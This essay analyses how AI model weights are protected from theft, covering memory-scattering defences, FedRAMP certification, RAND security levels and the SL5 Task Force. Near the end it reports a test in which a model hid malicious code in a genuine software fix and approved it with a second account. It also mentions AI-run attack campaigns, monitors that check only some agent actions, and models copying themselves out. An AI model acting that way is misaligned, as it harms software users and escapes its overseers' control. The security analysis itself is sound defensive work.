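Jain and colleagues propose CloakLM, a software defence that needs no special chips. AI software usually stores each layer of a model in one continuous stretch of an accelerator's memory and loads the layers in order, so a thief who copies the raw memory can work out which numbers belong together. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents across memory in 2-megabyte pieces. It also fills the link between processor and accelerator with dummy traffic, which slows anyone using it to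 copy memory.

The tests used Nvidia L40S GPUs and models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters. Without the defence, the researchers rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from copied memory in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even a 64-megabyte model in the same time. That model has only 32 pieces, but the number of ways to arrange them is

$$32! \approx 2.6 \times 10^{35}$$

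so trying every order is hopeless. A cleverer thief might not have to. CloakLM doesn't encrypt the pieces, and patterns in the numbers might reveal which ones fit together. The researchers tested attacks that rely on the usual layout, and they describe their goal as raising the thief's costs, not guaranteeing secrecy.

A second attack reconstructs a model from traffic on the link. The test used a small image classifier and simulated the attack, because the real version needs custom hardware. Scrambling the layers reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, which is no better than guessing between two options.

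The cost in speed was small:

| Part of CloakLM | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Running the model with scattered memory | No measurable slowdown |
| Scattering the weights | About 1.5 seconds per GPU each time |
| Dummy traffic during loading | 9.1 extra seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 for the 30-billion one |

The loading delay is a little over one second per billion parameters. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about 20 minutes longer to load, although a large cluster could probably load parts of the model in parallel. The dummy traffic also raised the time to copy a 48-gigabyte model from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which gives a defender little extra time to react.

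CloakLM does not protect against a dishonest operator. It assumes that the server's operating system, hypervisor and drivers are trustworthy, because anyone who controls them can read the map of where each piece went. A cloud operator normally controls the hypervisor. CloakLM could help against a technician who taps a cable or a tenant who reaches the accelerator from another machine, and a developer could combine it with confidential computing.

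### Attaching conditions to the key

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers that send weights to a customer's own data centre or to a national cloud. The developer writes down the conditions under which a machine may decrypt the weights. A key broker checks the machine's attestation reports against those conditions and withholds the key if anything doesn't match. The developer can later withdraw permission.

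The exchange is much like the one in the 2025 paper. The standard mainly adds a common format for the conditions, which could save developers from building a separate system for every customer. Withdrawing permission stops a machine from getting the key again, but it can't retrieve weights that a thief has already copied in readable form.

The evidence that it works on real hardware comes mainly from the company OPAQUE, which says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers hosted on Azure and Google Cloud. The public demonstration proves much less, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), because it runs the broker and the protected workload as one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU.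 Passing them shows only that the code follows its own rules, so a developer would still have to test the hardware it planned to use.

The standard can't detect whether an attacker has already extracted a signing key from a chip, which is the weakness TEE.fail exposed. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

### Hardware built to hold weights

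A secure weight module would be a device designed from the start to protect weights from someone who has physical possession of it. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society which security projects mattered most. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof weight module came eighth. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers, but RAND had independent reviewers check whether such interests had influenced the recommendations.

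Engineers have yet to design and build the module. It would have to run the model inside its sealed hardware or keep a protected connection to accelerators that run it, because weights that left the module unencrypted would be as exposed as they are now. Technicians would also have to be able to cool, repair and replace the hardware without gaining access to the weights. Until the module exists, a developer that rents machines has to rely partly on the cloud company's promise not to open them.

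## Would a FedRAMP environment make the weights safer?

A developer that can't fully hide its weights from a cloud company has to rely on the company's staff, buildings and procedures, all of which FedRAMP assesses. Moving a copy of the weights into a government region with Class D certification would probably make that copy somewhat harder to steal. Much of the gain would come from the region itself, which has fewer tenants and a more restricted staff. The move would not protect copies stored elsewhere.

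### The same model in two regions

Suppose a developer keeps one copy of the 2-terabyte model in an ordinary AWS region and another in GovCloud, where the developer's service has Class D certification. AWS opens GovCloud accounts only for US organisations that pass its checks, and it staffs the region with US citizens. FedRAMP doesn't require a separate region like this. Google's High certification, for instance, covers many services in its ordinary commercial cloud.

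| Route of theft | What the government region changes | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Separate accounts, limits on sessions and remote privileged commands | Some protection, mostly for developers with weak controls of their own |
| Another tenant | Only approved tenants; the same isolation technology | Some protection from the region; only evidence from certification |
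| Cloud staff | Screening, access agreements and procedures for insider incidents | Protection against individuals; nothing against a theft that the company orders |
| Physical access | Separate control and monitoring of access to the system | A little protection, plus evidence that the guards and alarms work |
| Supply chain | Signed components, but largely the same chips and software | Mostly evidence |
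| Slow exfiltration | A duty to prevent hidden transfers and test the defences | Some protection, but no required speed limit |

GovCloud has its own logins, so a password stolen from the developer's commercial account won't work there. But if the same engineers run both copies from the same laptops, an intruder on one of those laptops could wait for them to log in to either. Anthropic already requires hardware keys, hourly logins and a second person's approval, so Class D would add little to its defences here. A developer that rented machines in GovCloud without certifying its own service would gain even less, because no assessor would look at how it manages its accounts.

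A FedRAMP environment's checks on tenants should keep out most anonymous criminals, though perhaps not a state using a convincing front company. A developer that rents whole servers faces little risk from other tenants, inside or outside a FedRAMP environment.

Malicious code in the hypervisor or in a chip's firmware would probably reach both regions, because AWS uses largely the same designs in each. Class D's rule on signed components makes it harder for an outsider to introduce a fake component, but it offers much less protection against an employee who can get a harmful update signed.

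A small government service could have a real advantage against slow exfiltration. A service for 100,000 officials might send out only 3 gigabytes of text a day. If output were capped at that level, a thief would need almost two years to copy the whole model, even using the entire allowance. FedRAMP doesn't require such a cap, so the developer would have to set it.

FedRAMP wants providers to certify their commercial services instead of building separate government versions. If they do, certification won't give the copies of a model in those services a government region's restrictions on staff and tenants.

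### What certification adds to a provider's own promises

A provider may patch its servers as quickly and screen its staff as carefully in an uncertified region as in a certified one. With certification, an outside assessor tests these practices, and the provider must meet deadlines for fixing flaws and reporting incidents that affect agencies. It can lose federal customers if it stops meeting these requirements.

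Lying about FedRAMP controls can also lead to criminal charges. ProPublica reported that in December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee who allegedly misled agencies about a cloud platform's security and hid its flaws from assessors. The former employee has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors haven't charged Accenture, which says it brought the matter to the government. The threat of prosecution makes a provider's security documents more credible than a marketing page, at least where the documents make specific claims.

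### How it compares with SOC 2 and ISO 27001

Many commercial customers rely on two more general frameworks, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and Anthropic has passed audits under both.

| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | FedRAMP Class D on the Rev5 route |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Controls that protect a company's service | How a company manages security risks | One cloud service that agencies use |
| Who chooses the controls | The company, to meet general criteria | The company, after assessing its risks against a list of 93 controls | FedRAMP, from NIST's catalogue: 409 controls |
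| Who checks | An accounting firm | A certification body | A recognised assessor, then an agency and FedRAMP |
| How often | Usually every year | A yearly check and a full review every three years | A yearly assessment, plus regular reports to agencies |

A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. A Type 2 report is therefore much better evidence that a company follows its own rules.

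FedRAMP Class D is stricter than SOC 2 or ISO 27001 because a provider can't leave out a difficult control without explaining the gap to the government. But SOC 2 and ISO 27001 can cover more systems. A developer can include its training clusters and research systems in an ISO 27001 audit, while FedRAMP would normally exclude them. A customer has to read the audit's scope to know whether the developer included them. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 27001 sets a standard specifically for model weights, and under all three frameworks the company under review pays the auditor.

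### The review of Microsoft's GCC High

Certification is useful as evidence only if the reviewers can see how a system works. GCC High is a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government work. It isn't the part of Azure that developers rent to run their models, so its review is only indirect evidence about how secure model weights are.

In March 2026, ProPublica reconstructed FedRAMP's review of Microsoft's GCC High from internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020, and FedRAMP started its review that April. The reviewers asked for diagrams of how data moved between servers and where Microsoft encrypted it. Microsoft found this too hard to do for every service, so the reviewers suggested starting with email. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy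 that didn't show where the data was encrypted and decrypted. FedRAMP spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, then gave up in October 2023.

A new team restarted the review in 2024. It managed to examine only two of the many services, email and Teams, and found problems with how Microsoft scanned for flaws and fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. A refusal would have disrupted the agencies that already used it.

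Microsoft told ProPublica that it had supplied "comprehensive documentation", had never received the team's final criticisms and had met the conditions. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, said FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so something was always missing. Members of the FedRAMP team said Amazon and Google routinely provided this level of detail.

A former FedRAMP reviewer said that Coalfire and Kratos, two assessors that Microsoft paid, had privately admitted they couldn't get enough information for a proper assessment. Kratos said it would never approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and that Microsoft had submitted every required diagram. Coalfire declined to respond.

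The missing diagrams show that a service could get FedRAMP's highest level of authorisation while the government's reviewers couldn't tell how well it protected data. They don't prove that Microsoft's encryption was weak. ProPublica called the authorisation decision highly unusual, so it may be poor evidence about AWS GovCloud or Google. The case also gives some support to detailed reviews, because one reviewer told Justice officials that whenever the team saw inside a closed part of the system, it found a problem.

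FedRAMP may now have less time for that kind of work. It had roughly two dozen employees in early 2026, about one for every 28 services it tested in July. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, didn't answer questions about GCC High. It said FedRAMP now had stronger oversight, and that the program's role was to give agencies enough information, not to decide whether a service was secure enough.

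FedRAMP authorisation hasn't kept attackers out of Microsoft's government services either. In 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into GCC, the cheaper version of GCC High, which FedRAMP had already authorised.

### Engineers in China and their escorts

Screened staff are one of the best reasons to prefer a government region. The Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the department's cloud systems. Microsoft worked around the requirement by using "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances.

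An engineer in China would take on a repair, meet an escort on a video call and send commands, which the escort entered into the federal system. One staffing company had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of sessions a month. Its job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour and required a clearance, but listed technical skills only as preferred. A current escort said they trusted the engineers' work not to be malicious but couldn't really tell. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort wouldn't notice a harmful script with an innocent name, but thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

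Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received training, and that an internal process reviewed requests. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the department's IT, at first struggled to find anyone who knew about the programme. Fox News reported that the agency later said the department used escorts in "select unclassified environments" to solve advanced problems.

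Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft gave the department in February 2025. The plan described escorts for "non-screened personnel" but didn't mention that these people could be foreigners working abroad. The department's IT agency accepted it. Microsoft had demonstrated the process to Kratos, its assessor, but not directly to federal officials. An assessor can check whether a provider follows such a procedure, but this helps little if the officials who approve it don't realise what it allows.

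Later in July, ProPublica found that Microsoft used similar escorts in GCC, where parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce Departments kept data. AWS said it didn't use staff in China to support federal contracts, and Oracle gave a similar answer. Google said it had no escort programme and that the staff who supported its sensitive systems met the government's citizenship and clearance rules.

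Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems that month. In August, according to ProPublica, the department sent the company a letter of concern, ordered an outside audit and opened an investigation into whether the engineers had done any harm. In September the department banned cloud providers from using staff in China on its systems. ProPublica reported that escorts for other foreign engineers must now understand the technology involved, and that providers must log each command and the engineer's country of origin. Microsoft said it would comply.

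There is no public evidence that an escorted engineer stole weights or anything else. But the security plan covered Azure Government, the platform where Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to agencies. An escort who couldn't read a script might not have noticed one that copied a model file. Other defences, such as storage permissions or an egress limit, could still have stopped the copy, and the sessions left a record.

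### What the baselines leave out

FedRAMP takes its controls from a catalogue that NIST wrote for all kinds of information systems. A provider can apply many of these controls to weights, but none of them reflects how large the files are or how few people need to read them directly. NIST is still developing additions that cover AI systems, including their weights.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) uses the same catalogue and adds protections against the strongest attackers. These include isolated areas for weights and physical limits on how fast data can leave them, neither of which Class D requires.

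### The copies that stay outside

The developer described earlier, with three commercial regions and one government region, also keeps copies for training, research and internal tools. Suppose that each of the six uncertified copies has a 2% chance of theft in a year and that certification halves this for the government copy. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy is

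$$1 - 0.98^{6} \times 0.99 \approx 12.3\%$$

If the government copy were no better protected than the others, the chance would be 13.2%. Without a government copy, it would be 11.4%. These percentages are invented, but with any similar numbers, even a well-protected extra copy adds some risk, and it makes the model safer overall only if it replaces a weaker one.

New models may also reach government environments late. Claude Gov, for example, lagged behind Anthropic's best public model in February 2026. The newest weights are usually the most worth stealing, and before release they are normally stored outside FedRAMP. If new chips also reach government regions late, protections that depend on them, such as confidential computing across a whole rack, may be delayed too.

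A FedRAMP-style programme for AI developers themselves could reach more of these copies. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to raise developers' security, drawing on seven compliance programmes in industries such as nuclear power and health care. It rates authorisation for federal use "medium" on security, because it would bind only developers that wanted government business, and very strict rules might put some of them off. Only mandatory government standards for all developers of high-risk models are rated "high", and those standards would also burden the industry most.

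### Which RAND level Class D reaches

RAND (2024) lists compliance with FedRAMP High as one of the 147 measures that a system needs for SL4, so a Class D environment does not by itself provide SL4 security. SL4 also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave, confidential computing and four independent layers of security, none of which Class D requires.

No published source appears to place Class D on RAND's scale, but a Class D government region probably reaches SL2 and meets a good part of SL3. GovCloud meets SL3's requirement for a dedicated cloud network. SL3 also includes the measures in SP 800-171, and Class D should cover most of them because NIST derived SP 800-171 largely from its moderate baseline.

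Most of the gaps at SL3 concern the weights themselves. RAND calls for sensitive access to require approval from several people, for staff to reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and for traps to be set for intruders. A developer could add all of these in GovCloud and plausibly reach SL3 for the copy of the weights stored there. It could add most of them in a commercial region too, so moving to Class D probably raises the protection of a carefully run service by less than one level.

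## What would it take to withstand a state attacker?

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, no frontier developer can yet stop a state that uses new attack chains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

Anthropic's July policy recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 across the industry for models that could automate AI research. Even that may be one level too low, because such a model would probably be a top priority for leading states, and only SL5 is meant to stop their top-priority operations.

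### What SL4 and SL5 add

Many of the measures RAND adds at SL4 and SL5 reduce the number of machines and people a spy can target. The developer keeps fewer copies of the weights and gives fewer people access to them. Staff work with the weights through hardened interfaces, which are narrow programs that return results without letting anyone copy the files. Against the strongest attackers, RAND emphasises physical limits on how fast data can leave, special hardware to hold the weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research.

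RAND didn't sort its measures by how well they suit a shared commercial cloud, but a rough sorting looks like this:

| Measure | Could a commercial region adopt it? | Conflict with serving many regions |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies and authorised people | Partly | Each new region needs another copy |
| Hardened interfaces | Yes | Little |
| Hardware cap on outgoing data | Yes, on dedicated machines | Severe for a busy public service |
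| Isolated network | For training and research only | Customers can't reach the model over the internet |
| Confidential computing | Yes, on chips that support it | Some lost speed |
| Supply-chain checks | Yes, but the cloud company must do most of the work | More equipment to check |
| Strict physical control | Only in separate rooms or buildings | Vetted staff and special construction at every site |

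The hardware cap conflicts badly with a large public service. Suppose a developer wants the theft of the 2-terabyte model to take at least a year, even if the thief compresses it 16-fold and uses the whole connection. The most data that can leave each day is

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{16 \times 365\ \text{days}} \approx 342\ \text{million bytes per day}$$

or about 57 million words. This would be enough to give 5,000 researchers more than 11,000 words each. But the public service with ten million users in the earlier example sends out 300 gigabytes a day, almost 900 times the limit. Compressing the text would narrow that gap without closing it. A developer could therefore protect an internal research model this way much more easily than one it sells to the public.

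### The SL5 Task Force

The most detailed public design comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that started in March 2025. In *Security*, a talk given that May, Thiergart (2025) described a group of about 40 people that wanted to make SL5 possible for US developers within three years. By March 2026, its technical track had 100 people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists chip providers and data-centre operators among the participants. A developer needs their help because it can't redesign chips and buildings alone.

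The task force wants frontier infrastructure to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, with developers able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The first draft of its standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, covers only the parts that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

Their design puts every system that reads the weights in a "weight enclave", which is a separate network in a single building, unlike the enclaves inside chips. It runs only tested and signed code, and nobody can write and run new code there directly. Hardware caps outgoing data so tightly that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed. Researchers, and AI models running experiments, work in a larger network around the enclave. That network can span several sites but has no connection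 to the outside world, so the design doesn't cover a public service.

Staff would use encrypted drives to carry anything too large to send under the cap. This arrangement could rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates. For a trillion-parameter model, a single full update at 16 bits per parameter is 2 terabytes. Thiergart and colleagues suggest exchanging updates by drive once a day, though they call the idea speculative. The drives would also need very careful protection, since a single drive could hold the whole model.

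The buildings would follow some of the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Shielding would stop equipment from leaking information through radio signals, and windows would be allowed only where safety codes require them. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times, and anyone without the highest level of vetting would need an escort. Suppliers would be assessed continuously, and staff would inspect critical hardware, for example with X-rays, before using it.

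Several parts of this design depend on unsolved problems. Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial AI chips fall short of SL5. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on the main processor to keep other software out of their memory. A thief might also leak data by combining several operations that are each authorised. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help, and there is no reliable way to detect poisoned training data. Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect against AI models that try to copy themselves out, but left specific measures for a later draft.

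### Federal plans for secure data centres

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST has since published a first draft of SP 800-239, which analyses threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the draft's recommendations as basic. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) included the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a data-centre framework from CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards.

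Existing standards are poorly suited to stopping a state attacker. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* argues that monitoring tools designed for office networks may not keep up with the volume of data AI systems move. Operators may also hesitate to shut down a compromised cluster because lost computing time is expensive. Until a dedicated standard exists, the foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to a proven baseline, as the SL5 Task Force has done with NIST's catalogue.

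Even with a standard, someone has to pay for the data centres. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo, the lead author on RAND's weight-security report, proposes that the US government study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible and then build small pilots. The pilots would run models but not train them, and could house a model in an emergency if its importance became clear only after training. Full-scale centres would follow, owned by the government and run with private partners, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories.

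Nevo estimates that the full-scale centres would cost tens of billions of dollars but doesn't break down the figure, so it is only a rough guide. The wider programme, which also covers software, chips and staff, would take two to three years to coordinate. Nevo thinks a highly secure AI data centre is unlikely to be built without government support.

Many experts agree that companies can't withstand a state attacker alone. In the July 2026 research agenda by Gekker and colleagues, experts gave top priority to a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Deterrence could help even where a technical defence would fail, but only if the victim can work out who attacked. Partnerships to fund security that no single company could justify came sixth. The experts also ranked projects by value for money, and the top six included shared guidance, standards for realistic test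 attacks and plans for responding to incidents. None of the six involved new hardware, so the projects that offer the best value are mostly different from the work SL5 needs.

### Anthropic's security roadmap

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of starting "moonshot" security projects to prepare for a time when the world's best-resourced attackers might target it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists candidates including continuous staff vetting and the use of confidential computing throughout a model's development. In April, Anthropic chose to build a small mock-up of its research systems under extreme security and to develop a way to check which weights produced an answer.

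A month later, Anthropic postponed the first stage of the mock-up from May to the end of September so it could speed up more ordinary security work. It also wrote that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

The October update was more encouraging. Anthropic had built prototype isolated environments and run work in them to measure how much they would reduce productivity, though it didn't publish the results. It had postponed the matching physical security to work on other things. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future", but didn't say whether these would include models that customers use. The second project, which checks which weights produced an answer, also led to a working prototype, but it helps more against tampering than theft.

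Anthropic's largest security goal is to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements across the company by 1 July 2027. In October it added the physical security of data centres, because it is building more of its own. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to have AI check them for spies and other threats. In August, according to the blogger's summary, one of the company's monitors checked only 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents and only 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools.

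The main difficulty is timing. Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. The SL5 Task Force aims to make SL5 protection possible by 2028 or 2029. If both dates hold, the models most worth stealing will exist for at least a year before anyone can protect them at SL5.

### Lessons from other dangerous industries

Competition discourages a company from paying for this kind of security on its own. Nevo points out that a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft, and falls behind if it spends heavily while its rivals don't. Other industries, such as nuclear power and chemicals, have faced similar problems. Mitch and colleagues studied what made those industries' security regimes work, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

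The research found that successful regimes need four things: an organisation with enough authority and expertise, clear security requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or lost benefits for companies that fall short. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and security had more gaps. The rules also worked better when they matched each company's risk and resources, and when the people affected had a say in them.

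Mitch and colleagues then designed three regimes for AI and compared them with voluntary cooperation:

| Approach | How it would work | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | A new federal institute inspects developers of high-risk models and runs its own test attacks | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | An AI extension of FedRAMP approves developers that want government business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
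| Industry certification | A consortium sets rules, and outside auditors check its members | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Government shares intelligence, expertise and help with vetting | Low | Low | Low |

Only the government standards would explicitly aim to stop states, and they would need a new law. Mitch and colleagues think government-led rules may be justified if advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that lighter arrangements make more sense if the risk is smaller. Their ratings are judgements about regimes that don't exist yet, but the nuclear and chemical examples show that governments can impose strict security on private companies.

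### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders

Stronger AI hacking tools make the need for better security more urgent. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state campaign that used AI to carry out much of an attack autonomously. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) found that every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had since begun using AI this way. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of this method. The attackers SL3 is meant to stop may therefore gain methods that only a state could use a year earlier.

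In July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, without their normal safeguards and with internet access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says a model took action against real targets in ten of those runs. In the most serious case, a model attempted the kind of patient supply-chain attack that SL4 and SL5 are designed to prevent. It tried to hide malicious code inside a genuine fix for a piece of public software and used a second account to approve the change, though it had chosen the wrong target.

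Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. By October Anthropic had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters. In all 24 comparisons, the system matched or beat the best submission from outside testers, and it took one or two days, while they had taken weeks or months. Filters are very different from networks, but the result suggests that AI can make a defender's own testing much faster.

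Nevo expects attackers to benefit first from new tools, because they can use them immediately, while defenders have to test and approve each change before installing it on critical systems. This seems right for an ordinary cloud, where large companies may depend on billions of lines of code. The balance could be better for defenders in a weight enclave that runs a small amount of approved software, since they could check all of it. A hardware cap on outgoing data is more robust still, because finding a software flaw doesn't make the connection faster, but the cap doesn't stop an insider from carrying out a drive.

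### Whether developers should wait for it

Some people think developers should have security that can withstand a state attacker before they train more capable models, because better security can't recover weights that a state has already copied. Anthropic's policy was closer to this view until version 3 removed the company's duty to restrict training when its security was inadequate. Zvi Mowshowitz's objection to guarding Model 2 with only ASL-3 precautions suggests a similar view.

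Anthropic now argues that one careful company can't solve the problem by stopping. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. That is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but also a convenient one for a company that wants to keep building. The argument is much weaker against a rule covering every leading developer, which Anthropic says it would prefer.

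Nevo proposes developing the tools for SL5 now without requiring anyone to use them yet. This would avoid most of the delay to research and leave the government free to act later. But even if the task force meets its target, a developer that discovered a dangerous ability only after training would need up to six months to reach SL5, and a state could steal the weights in the meantime.

SL5 would also restrict research. Staff couldn't freely run new code alongside the weights, and a developer might have to give up training across several sites. The largest companies could cope with these restrictions most easily. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict rules could keep small firms out and harm US competitiveness. Applying the rules only to the most capable models would spare most small firms, though not one that trained such a model.

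Another objection to spending billions on protecting model weights is that rivals will catch up anyway. In September Anthropic again accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The blogger who summarised the August report considers the open model GLM 5.3 as capable as Claude Mythos 5. If so, a state would gain little by stealing Mythos 5.

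Distillation is getting somewhat harder, however. Anthropic now hides or rewrites parts of Claude Fable 5's reasoning before customers see it. Other models that the company trained on the altered answers gained clearly less skill at coding and hacking, though results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls these defences "not yet highly robust".

The objection is also much weaker for models that a developer keeps to itself. Outsiders can't easily distil a model whose answers they never see, and open models may not match it for some time. If such a model can speed up AI research, even a few months' use could be very valuable to a state. SL5 would interfere least with these models because they have no public customers, so they are the best place to start. Mowshowitz adds that even very good security mainly deals with theft and perhaps misuse by staff, and would do little about a developer that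 gained too much power from its own model or lost control of it.
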